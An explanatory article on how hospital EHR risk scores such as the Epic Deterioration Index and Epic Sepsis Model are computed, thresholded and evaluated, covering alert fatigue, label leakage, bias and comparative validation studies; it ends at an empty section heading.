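# Risk scores and severity thresholds in electronic health records: alert design and alert fatigue

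## Risk scores, thresholds and alerts: the basic terms

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or medical practice keeps and works on its patients' records. The software can use each patient's age, diagnoses, drugs, blood results and vital signs to estimate how likely the patient is to have some harmful event in the coming hours or years. Many hospitals and practices run such estimates on all their patients and have the software warn staff when an estimate passes a set level. These warnings are one form of clinical decision support (CDS), which includes any EHR function that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings. Hospitals use the warnings because staff who look after many patients can miss the early signs that one of them is getting worse. The warnings also take time and attention, and clinicians who receive too many of them, or too many irrelevant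 ones, respond to them less well, which researchers call alert fatigue.

### From the chart to the bedside

In this invented example, a 78-year-old woman with pneumonia is on a general medical ward. Her hospital follows a procedure that Stanford Hospital in California introduced on four medical units during 2021. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. At two in the afternoon, a nurse measures her breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation, and the readings go into her record.

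Stanford's electronic health record, made by Epic, includes the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), a score from 0 to 100 for an inpatient's risk of deterioration. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures, even when no one is looking at the patient's chart. Deterioration here means a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiopulmonary arrest, or death in hospital. A rapid response team is a group of staff with critical-care skills who come to ward patients when they get worse. *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration* (2025) lists nurses, respiratory therapists and physicians as common members.

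The new readings raised the woman's score from 58 to 67, above Stanford's threshold of 65. Her doctor may see the new score in a column of the patient list, and in many hospitals the number also changes colour when it crosses a threshold. *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), from Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group that uses the same index, explains to physicians how to add that column and points them to a summary report that shows which factors contribute to the score.

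At Stanford, the software also automatically alerts the patient's nurse and physician. The alert includes instructions to hold a short structured meeting, called a "huddle", and work through a checklist of possible reasons for the decline. They are expected to consider preventive steps but are not required to take any. They may change her antibiotic, agree on what to do if she needs more oxygen overnight, or decide that she is no sicker than they expected. An emergency nearby may also keep them from meeting.

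Specialists call the detecting part of such a system the afferent limb and the responding part the efferent limb, as *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) explains. The score belongs to the afferent limb. Even an accurate score does not help the patient if nobody responds or if the responders can do nothing useful.

### What makes a score a population score

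The EDI is a population risk score, meaning that the software automatically calculates the risk of an event for everyone in a defined group, here all adults on the ward. A doctor can get the same kind of number by entering one patient's figures into a calculator, but only for a patient the doctor already had a question about. Because a population score needs no prior suspicion, it can identify a patient nobody was worried about, but it also produces scores for hundreds of people who are in no danger.

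*Driving Quality and Performance Measurement* (2010), by the National Quality Forum, an American body that endorses measures of the quality of care, lists four things that can trigger a decision-support rule: a user's request, an update to the patient's data, an act in the record such as opening a chart or placing an order, and the passing of time. Population scores are triggered by data updates and time. Stanford's index runs on a schedule. The Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System (Q-ADDS), an Australian score described in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, produces a new result for each new set of vital signs. The Forum's example of a timed rule is a nightly search of a target population for women aged 40 or over who have not had a mammogram in the past 24 months.

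In hospital the main kinds are deterioration scores, such as the EDI, and sepsis scores, such as the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM), both supplied within Epic's record. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection. Both kinds of score predict risk hours ahead. Scores for people living at home predict risk months or years ahead and cover a register of patients. The US Veterans Health Administration, which provides care for former members of the armed forces, uses a programme called REACH VET to find the patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide. Its tool STORM scores patients with opioid prescriptions for the risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event. In British general practice, QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. A practice can run it across its whole register as a population score, or a doctor can use it as an ordinary calculator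 during a consultation. The electronic Frailty Index, also British, fits the definition loosely because it gives the share of 36 listed health problems that an older patient's record contains, which is correlated with risk but is not a probability.

### Thresholds, bands, displays and overrides

A threshold is the score at or above which the system changes what it shows or does, and one score may have several thresholds. The scores between two thresholds form a severity band, a range with one label and usually one colour, such as green, yellow or red. Bands often come with instructions. Q-ADDS, for example, runs from 0 to "8+", and the prescribed response rises from more frequent observations at the lower scores to an immediate call to the medical emergency team. A patient can reach a high band because one vital sign is very abnormal or because several are moderately abnormal, so two patients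 with the same colour may need quite different help.

On some risk scores, a higher number means lower risk. On the Rothman Index, an older commercial deterioration score, 100 means minimum risk and the number falls as the patient declines, according to *The Rothman Index predicts unplanned readmissions to intensive care*. When Houston Methodist replaced that index with the EDI in 2021, a reading of 90 changed from a sign of low risk to a sign of high risk.

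Once a score crosses a threshold, the record can show this in two broad ways. An interruptive alert is a message, usually a pop-up, that the user must answer or dismiss before continuing work. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) defines it by this requirement for action or acknowledgment. A passive display is a score, icon or colour that is visible in the record but requires no response. Users have to seek this information out themselves, as Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) note in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. A message to a phone or pager falls somewhere between the two, because it interrupts the person but doesn't block the software.

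To override an alert is to dismiss it or to continue without doing what it recommends, whether or not that decision is sound. In *Reducing Alert Burden in Electronic Health Records*, McGreevey, Mallozzi and colleagues (2020) contrast a clinician who judges that a drug's likely benefit far exceeds its risk with one who overrides by reflex after a long run of alerts, though both may click the same button. The National Quality Forum's classification distinguishes overriding an alert from delegating, postponing or ignoring it, and allows for asking the clinician to give a reason. Ignoring a passive display is harder to detect because the display requires no response that the software could record.

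### Alerts that follow an order and alerts that follow a patient's state

The first decision support most clinicians encounter is a drug warning. When they start to prescribe, the software compares the new order with the patient's allergies and other medicines and shows a pop-up if it finds a conflict. These alerts are called order-triggered because the clinician's own action sets them off. A risk-score alert is state-triggered, meaning that a change in the patient or the patient's data sets it off, even if the clinician has done nothing.

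*Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* describes a clear example of an order-triggered alert. Each time a prescriber in one American health system began a prescription for an opioid or a benzodiazepine (a class of sedatives), the software searched the patient's record for listed signs of possible misuse. If it found any, a pop-up blocked the prescriber from continuing until they overrode the alert or cancelled the prescription. The system used a rule to look for patients at risk, so it computed no score and nobody had to choose a threshold on a scale.

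Order-triggered and state-triggered alerts pose different design problems. An order-triggered alert can go to the person placing the order as they place it, and they only have to decide whether to continue, change the order or cancel it. With a state-triggered alert, someone has to decide in advance whom to tell, and that person may be with another patient or off shift when the score crosses the threshold. The recipient usually has to go and assess the patient, which takes far longer than changing a prescription. An order happens once, but a sick patient's score can stay above the threshold all night, so the hospital must also decide how often the software should repeat the alert.

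Some tools combine both. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes software for general practitioners that checks the treatment of people with this irregular heart rhythm. It runs when the doctor opens the patient's record, prescribes a drug or records a diagnosis, or when a new laboratory result comes in. Some hospital risk-score alerts work similarly: the patient's state triggers the alert, but it appears only when a clinician next opens the chart.

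### Counting right and wrong flags

Judging a score at a given threshold means sorting patients by whether the system flagged them and whether they had the event. In an example with invented numbers, a hospital scores 1,000 ward patients, and 40 of them get worse.

| | Got worse | Did not get worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

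Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the system flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the system does not flag, here 864 of 960, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 24 of 120, or 20%. The number needed to evaluate is how many flagged patients staff must assess, on average, to find one true case. It equals 1 divided by the PPV, which is 5 here.

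The system sorted 888 of 1,000 patients correctly, but that share is a poor guide to its performance because a system that never flagged anyone would sort 960 correctly.

Sensitivity and specificity leave out how common the event is, and this is the main complaint in Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*. The PPV includes it:

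PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of scored patients who have the event, 4% in the example. The formula gives 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.096), which is the same 20%. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients get worse, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the system flags 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. The PPV drops to about 11%, and staff must assess about nine patients to find one who will get worse. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the rate of deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 per patient-day, so the second example is more realistic. They also argue that a PPV below 50%, which doctors would usually reject in a diagnostic test, can be acceptable here because the event may be fatal and the check is brief.

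Even for the same software, all these figures depend on whether one counts patients, patient-days or single score readings, and on how soon after the flag the event must occur.

The measures so far describe a score at one threshold, while the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the C-statistic) describes it across all thresholds. It is the probability that the score ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it. The example has 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs. If the patient who got worse has the higher score in 30,720 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC includes thresholds that no hospital would use because they would cause far too many false alarms.

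Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Among patients whom a well-calibrated score puts at 10% risk, about one in ten has the event. Suppose the predicted risk of the 120 flagged patients averaged 40%. Only 20% got worse, so the predictions were on average twice as high as they should have been. Halving every patient's predicted risk would correct this group's average without changing the ranking, so the AUROC would stay at 0.80. A good AUROC is therefore not evidence of good calibration. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) called calibration the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. Poor calibration makes a hospital flag the wrong number of patients if it alerts staff about everyone above a set probability, but it matters little if the hospital only ranks patients by risk. The EDI's 0 to 100 scale is not a percentage, so a score of 65 does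 not mean a 65% chance of getting worse.

### How the scores came about

Computer prompts to doctors are half a century old. McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders*, tested outpatient clinic reminders to check a symptom, order a test or change a treatment. Drug warnings spread with computerised ordering, and the review *Medication-related clinical decision support in computerized provider order entry systems* (2007) advised hospitals to find out which types of decision support their ordering software could handle.

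Risk scores for ward patients began separately, on paper. Evidence had built up that vital signs were often abnormal for hours before a cardiac arrest or death, and in 1997 Morgan, Williams and Wright published the first early warning score in Britain. Nurses gave each of five vital signs 0 to 3 points, using a chart with coloured bands, and added them up. A heart rate of 111 to 129 beats a minute earned 2 points, according to *Monitoring Vital Signs*. Hospitals then made so many versions that the Royal College of Physicians issued a common one in 2012, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which also set out who should respond and how quickly (Williams, 2017, *The National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*). Its 2017 revision, NEWS2, runs from 0 to 20, and NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use it, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS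 or NEWS2)* (2026).

Software first took over adding up the points. Later, developers fitted the weights to the records of past patients instead of relying on experts to set the points, which is what "machine-learned" means for these scores. The method can be an old one. The EDI, for example, is an ordinal logistic regression, a standard statistical model for ordered outcomes. The larger change was in the data. NEWS2 uses only vital signs, and *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) lists age, frailty and laboratory results among the things NEWS2 leaves out. The EDI includes age and laboratory results, which are already in the record.

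## How a risk score is computed inside the record, and how well it predicts

### From chart entries to a number

The EDI uses readings and results that nurses, doctors and laboratories already add to the record during their normal work. Every 15 minutes, the software gathers what it needs for each inpatient. Houston Methodist lists the inputs as age, recent vital signs and laboratory results, use of extra oxygen, the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside rating of consciousness from 3 to 15) and a neurological assessment that the record stores only as within defined limits or not. Houston Methodist counted 16 variables in 2021, whereas Gallo and colleagues counted 31 measures at Stanford. The counts may differ because one variable, such as blood pressure, can supply more than one measure. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for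 a Stanford trial, each run uses the most recent available data, so the software reuses the old reading if no new one has arrived.

The software then multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. An ordinal logistic regression like the EDI ranks the possible outcomes from harmless to worst and estimates the chance that a patient will reach a given level, k, or a worse one. In its standard form the formula is:

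P(level k or worse) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−L), where L = aₖ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x values are the inputs, the b values are the weights, and aₖ is a constant that is lower for rarer outcomes. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Epic trained the EDI to predict death within 38 hours, or an emergency team call or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours.

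Epic had not made the model's parameters public by 2021, as *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes, so the weights in this example are invented. Suppose L is −4.0 for the woman with pneumonia, which gives a risk of 1.8%. Her breathing rate then rises from 18 to 26 breaths a minute, and a nurse starts her on oxygen. If each extra breath a minute adds 0.08 to L and oxygen adds 0.70, L rises to −2.66. Her risk more than triples to 6.5%, though neither change is alarming alone.

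The software converts the result to the 0 to 100 scale and records it in the chart with the time. A four-day stay produces 384 scores, one every 15 minutes, and many of them are based on identical data. If nurses take vital signs every four hours, 15 of every 16 scores reuse vital signs from an earlier score.

### When the software runs the score

The University of Michigan built its own deterioration score, MCURES, which runs less often than Epic's. It uses eight inputs and runs every four hours from 1 a.m. to 9 p.m., according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*. A patient who worsens just after a run may wait almost four hours for a new score, but each score is more likely to reflect new observations.

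In outpatient clinics, software can run a score at check-in so that the result is ready when the doctor opens the chart, but patients who never make an appointment get no score. A registry run includes them by scoring every registered patient overnight or once a month. Its inputs may be months old, and because the patient isn't in the building, someone has to phone or write before the score can be useful. Scoring registered patients every 15 minutes would add nothing, because their data hardly change from one day to the next.

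### Missing, outdated and unfamiliar data

Many patients' records lack some of the inputs. Developers often have the software fill in a typical value, which in effect assumes that any unmeasured input is normal. They can also choose a model that accepts missing values, or withhold the score until the data arrive.

Withholding early scores can leave some patients with sepsis without a timely warning, as happens with Epic's sepsis model (ESM). In 2022 Epic released a second version of the ESM, which replaced the original logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Its early scores varied too much in patients without a complete blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them during the first hour until that result is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction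 Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The study excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the system, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The accuracy figures therefore leave out patients for whom the model could not have given a usable warning.

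Outdated values are harder to spot than missing ones. Suppose a patient breathes normally at ten in the evening and the nurses let him sleep until six. The software produces 32 scores in that time, all using the same breathing rate. A doctor who checks the list at five sees a reassuringly steady number, even though nobody has checked on the patient for seven hours. Developers can reduce this problem by setting a maximum age for each input, after which the software treats it as missing.

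Changes in how staff work can also make a score less accurate, even when the software stays the same. The MCURES inputs include the position of the head of the bed and whether oxygen monitoring is intermittent or continuous. A worried nurse is more likely to choose continuous monitoring, so that input probably reflects some of the nurse's judgment. If the hospital put everyone on continuous monitoring, the input would no longer distinguish sicker patients, but the model would still give it the same weight.

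Risk scores are also less reliable for patients unlike those in the training data, and hospitals can't easily tell in advance whether their patients differ. Epic, for example, has not published detailed demographics for the patients it trained the EDI on. The 2026 review *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of the EDI covering 542,983 encounters and found an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic had reported from three sites. But results varied widely between hospitals. The review's I², a measure of disagreement between studies, was 97.2%, which means that chance explains very little of that variation.

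Fitting the model to local data does not remove the variation. All four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues had tuned the second ESM on their own past patients, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting sepsis that began before the patient reached the hospital, which was more common at MetroHealth. Half of MetroHealth's encounters also lasted about five hours or less. Many of these were probably emergency visits by people in no danger, and almost any score would rank them below a patient with sepsis.

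### Scores that detect what the clinician already suspects

To train a model, developers need past cases of the event it will predict and the time each one happened. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, for the original ESM, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset by when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs.

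In a hypothetical case, a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. The software reads the new orders at 12:15 and the risk score jumps. At one o'clock the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. In a later analysis of the records, the model seems to have predicted sepsis 45 minutes ahead, although it only reacted to the orders of a doctor who was already treating it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome.

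Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the original ESM's accuracy came from such scores. They analyzed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, moved the cut-off earlier in steps, and calculated PPV and sensitivity at Michigan's alert threshold of 6.

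| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sepsis-related order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model looks good in the first row but does no better than chance in the last. The middle row uses researchers' usual method for testing sepsis models, but it still includes scores from after treatment began. Performance fell most when Kamran and colleagues cut off the scores at the order for blood cultures (AUROC 0.53), a test that doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis. It hardly fell when they used the order for fluids (0.61).

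Leakage does not account for the whole drop. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when clinicians first acted and 79 when they met the criteria, so any model would have had less data at the earlier time. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the ESM, so more than half of the ESM's fall may reflect the shortage of early data. Using each stay's highest score may also make the test harder. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and had far more chances to record a high score. Still, the ESM would have caught one in five sepsis cases before doctors did.

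The second version of the ESM does much better on the same kind of test. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it to predict Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines suspected infection with organ failure, although its inputs still include medication administration and procedures. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. The original version's AUROC on the same patients was 0.65–0.84 even without that restriction. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

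Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays and calculated its accuracy in two ways. When they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%. When they counted every score separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%. The first method, which is the usual one, credits the model if a single score before onset was high, even if all the others were low. Clinicians see the scores one at a time, so the lower figures better reflect what a doctor can conclude from a single score on the screen.

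The Sepsis-3 onset time may also come too late to be a useful target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In cases like those, a model that warned four hours before onset would warn three hours after clinicians would, on average, have started treatment. Sepsis-3 also counts an infection as suspected only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis was missed by everyone does not appear in the data as a case.

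### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The ESM's developers chose the right illness to predict but the wrong time. A model can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. A well-known example is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing help and easier access to appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the score at a large academic hospital.

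The programmes were meant for people with the greatest health needs. The score predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year, because costs are easy to find in insurance claims and sick people generally cost more. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified. For those above the 55th percentile, the software sent their primary care doctor information from the record and prompted the doctor to consider enrolling them.

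Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The score did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

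The usual accuracy checks would not have found the problem, because they compare predicted costs with actual costs, and the two agreed. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with the patients' health. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Deterioration scores may have a milder form of the same problem. Whether a patient is transferred to intensive care depends on how sick they are, whether a bed is free, and whether anyone has noticed the decline. A patient who needed a transfer and did not get one, but survived, counts in the training data as someone who did not deteriorate.

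### How the deterioration scores compare

Hospitals had few direct comparisons of deterioration scores until *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on the same patients. The study used 362,926 encounters at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. Deterioration meant a transfer from a ward to intensive care or a death on a ward within 24 hours of a score, and it occurred in 16,693 encounters (4.6%). The six scores were the EDI, the Rothman Index, NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS (an older points score) and eCART (a commercial gradient-boosted model from the University of Chicago).

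The scales are not comparable, so Edelson and colleagues used NEWS as the reference. For the moderate-risk threshold, they chose the value on each other score whose sensitivity was closest to that of a NEWS of 5. For the high-risk threshold, they matched the specificity of a NEWS of 7, which gave values of 97 for eCART and 54 for the EDI.

| | eCART | NEWS | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.895 | 0.829 | 0.808 |
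| PPV per reading, moderate-risk threshold | 17.3% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| PPV per reading, high-risk threshold | 23.3% | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged, high-risk threshold | 76.1% | 67.3% | 53.7% |
| Median lead time, high-risk threshold | 11 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour |

NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, beat the EDI on every row. NEWS2 (0.831) and the Rothman Index (0.828) had almost the same AUROC as NEWS, and MEWS came last at 0.757. The EDI's median lead time was one hour partly because Edelson and colleagues entered a lead time of zero for every deterioration that a score missed, and the EDI missed 46% of them at this threshold. At the moderate-risk threshold, where it missed far fewer, its median lead time was 31 hours, the same as for NEWS.

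Counting patients instead of readings also narrows the gap in false alarms. At the high-risk threshold, 8,967 of the 37,996 patients flagged by the EDI got worse (about 24%), compared with 11,238 of the 51,491 flagged by NEWS (about 22%). By that count, the EDI's flags were no less reliable than those of NEWS, but the EDI missed more patients and flagged others late.

The EDI's accuracy also varied more between hospitals than eCART's did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.856 across the seven hospitals. The lowest value came from a small hospital with the oldest patients and the highest rate of transfers to intensive care, where MEWS did slightly better than the EDI and eCART reached 0.866. Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead partly to trend inputs. Two of its most heavily weighted variables are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours,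 and none of the other five scores uses either. Having the past day's range can also help a model distinguish a new abnormality from one the patient always has.

Edelson and Churpek both receive royalties from eCART, and Edelson has a stake in AgileMD, the company that sells it. Edelson and colleagues also treated the scores differently, calculating eCART and NEWS afterwards from the records, whereas the EDI and the Rothman Index ran live and staff could see them. The study therefore counted an EDI alert as a false alarm if it led a team to treat a patient who then avoided intensive care, and as a success if it prompted a transfer. The data don't show which effect was larger, though the results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts. Earlier studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt suggested the opposite result, that the EDI predicted deterioration better than NEWS. The Vanderbilt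 study counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, which may have favoured the EDI if staff could see its score when they made those calls.

*Complex models, marginal benefits* (2025), a much larger Danish study, compared NEWS with a gradient-boosted model to estimate how many more patients a better model would identify correctly. It covered more than two million admissions to 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023, and the outcome was death within 24 hours. The gradient-boosted model used vital signs, age, sex, laboratory results and a numerical summary of each patient's medical history. Because a patient whom doctors save looks like a false alarm, the study weighted patients according to how likely they were to receive treatment. The gradient-boosted model reached an AUROC of 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS.

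They then calculated the net benefit, which is the number of correct flags minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on how many false alarms a hospital would accept to find one true case. In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, the system flagged 24 correctly and 96 wrongly. If a hospital would accept nine false alarms per true case, the penalty is 96 ÷ 9, or about 11, and the net benefit is about 13 correct flags per 1,000 patients.

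By this measure the complex model gained very little. Its largest advantage over NEWS, at any risk threshold the researchers examined, was 1.8 more deaths correctly identified per 10,000 patients. The final version of the study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, covered 2,080,765 encounters. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes that version and reports an overall gain of 1.9 per 10,000, with a gain of 0.9 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

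The large gain therefore came among patients already in the top NEWS band, for whom British guidance calls for an emergency response. The complex model is better at telling which of these patients are likely to die within a day, which could help a stretched team decide whom to see first. It finds few dying patients among those whom NEWS rates as low-risk. The Danish researchers also tested a shorter NEWS without blood pressure and temperature. According to Yesil, dropping them reduced correct identifications by only 0.1 per 10,000 low-risk patients but by 60.2 per 10,000 high-risk patients.

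The Danish and Yale results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. About four in five of the events at Yale were transfers to intensive care. Many transferred patients don't die, and a better model may have more room to improve the prediction of transfers. Death within 24 hours is rarer and usually follows vital signs so abnormal that a simple score detects them.

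## How the threshold is chosen

Hospitals usually choose the threshold themselves, even when they buy the score. Epic suggests starting with a score of 25 for the second version of its sepsis model (ESM), according to Tuttle and colleagues, and leaves each health system to choose its own value after testing the model on its patients. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will get sicker, but it also flags more of those who won't. The best threshold depends mainly on how common the event is and on what staff must do after each alert.

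### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The PPV formula shows more clearly what a hospital can change when it is written in odds, which compare the number of patients who have the event with the number who don't:

PPV ÷ (1 − PPV) = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)] × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)]

The first bracket is how many times as often the system flags a patient who will have the event as one who won't. A hospital can increase it by using a better score or, usually, by raising the threshold. The second bracket is the odds that a patient will have the event, which depend on the patient population. If 1 patient in 100 has the event, the odds are 1 to 99, so for half of its alerts to be correct, the system would have to flag patients who will have the event 99 times as often as those who won't.

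Even very good scores fall far short of that. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department alert that used temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and white cell count. Its AUROC over 15 months was 0.953. The researchers set the threshold at a predicted risk of 5%, which gave a sensitivity of 76.4% and a specificity of 95.3%. The system therefore flagged patients with severe sepsis about 16 times as often as other patients. Yet the PPV was 5.8%, because severe sepsis occurred in roughly 4 of every 1,000 visits.

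A weaker score can have a higher PPV if the event is more common. In a simulated trial on past records, *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* (2022) reports a sensitivity of 69.7% and a specificity of 81.4%. The system was less than four times as likely to flag patients with sepsis as patients without it, but its PPV was 11.0% because 3.2% of the hospital stays involved sepsis.

The emergency department researchers also compared several thresholds with the judgment of triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival, and with a simple rule based on SIRS, an older set of signs of inflammation throughout the body.

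| Method | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS-derived rule | 21.6% | 17.2% | 0.8 |
| Triage nurse | 54.3% | 6.1% | 6.4 |
| Model, threshold 5% | 76.4% | 5.8% | 9.6 |
| Model, threshold 4% | 79.0% | 5.2% | 11.2 |
| Model, threshold 3.6% | 80.1% | 4.9% | 12.0 |

Lowering the model's threshold from 5% to 3.6% would catch about one more case of severe sepsis every five weeks, since the department saw fewer than one case a day. Over the same period, staff would deal with more than 80 extra false alarms. The PPV falls by less than one percentage point, but this understates the tradeoff because the PPV is an average over everyone flagged, including very sick patients whom any threshold would catch. When a hospital considers moving a threshold, it is more useful to look at the PPV among only the patients whom the change would add or remove.

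Patients counted as false alarms in these tables were not always well. In the ward study, the PPV was 11.0%, but 29.1% of flagged patients had a sepsis-related treatment or outcome within 48 hours of the first alert, such as a culture, an anti-infective drug or a transfer to intensive care. Some of the false alarms therefore concerned patients whose doctors were also worried about infection.

### The Michigan test of the Epic Sepsis Model

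The best-known test of a threshold in use is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which examined the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan. The study covered 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (6.6%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had claimed at least 0.76 in its information sheet, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation.

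The researchers set the threshold at 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold, the system flagged 6,971 hospital stays and missed 1,709 sepsis cases. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

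The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83% (29,775 of 35,903), and its positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients for each one with sepsis. The researchers first reported that number as 15, which Healthcare Innovation repeated, and later corrected it.

Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of patients. The rate was 12% among patients with an alert and 5.4% among those without one, so the absence of an alert offered little reassurance. If the hospital had flagged 6,971 stays at random, it would have caught about 463 cases instead of 843.

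Of the 843 patients, 660 had received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began, so the alert could have sped up treatment for only the other 183. Staff would have evaluated 38 patients for each of those 183. Among the patients with sepsis whom the model missed, about 60% also received antibiotics on time. The other 680 or so received them late or not at all, nearly four times the number the model could have helped.

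### From 8 evaluations to 109

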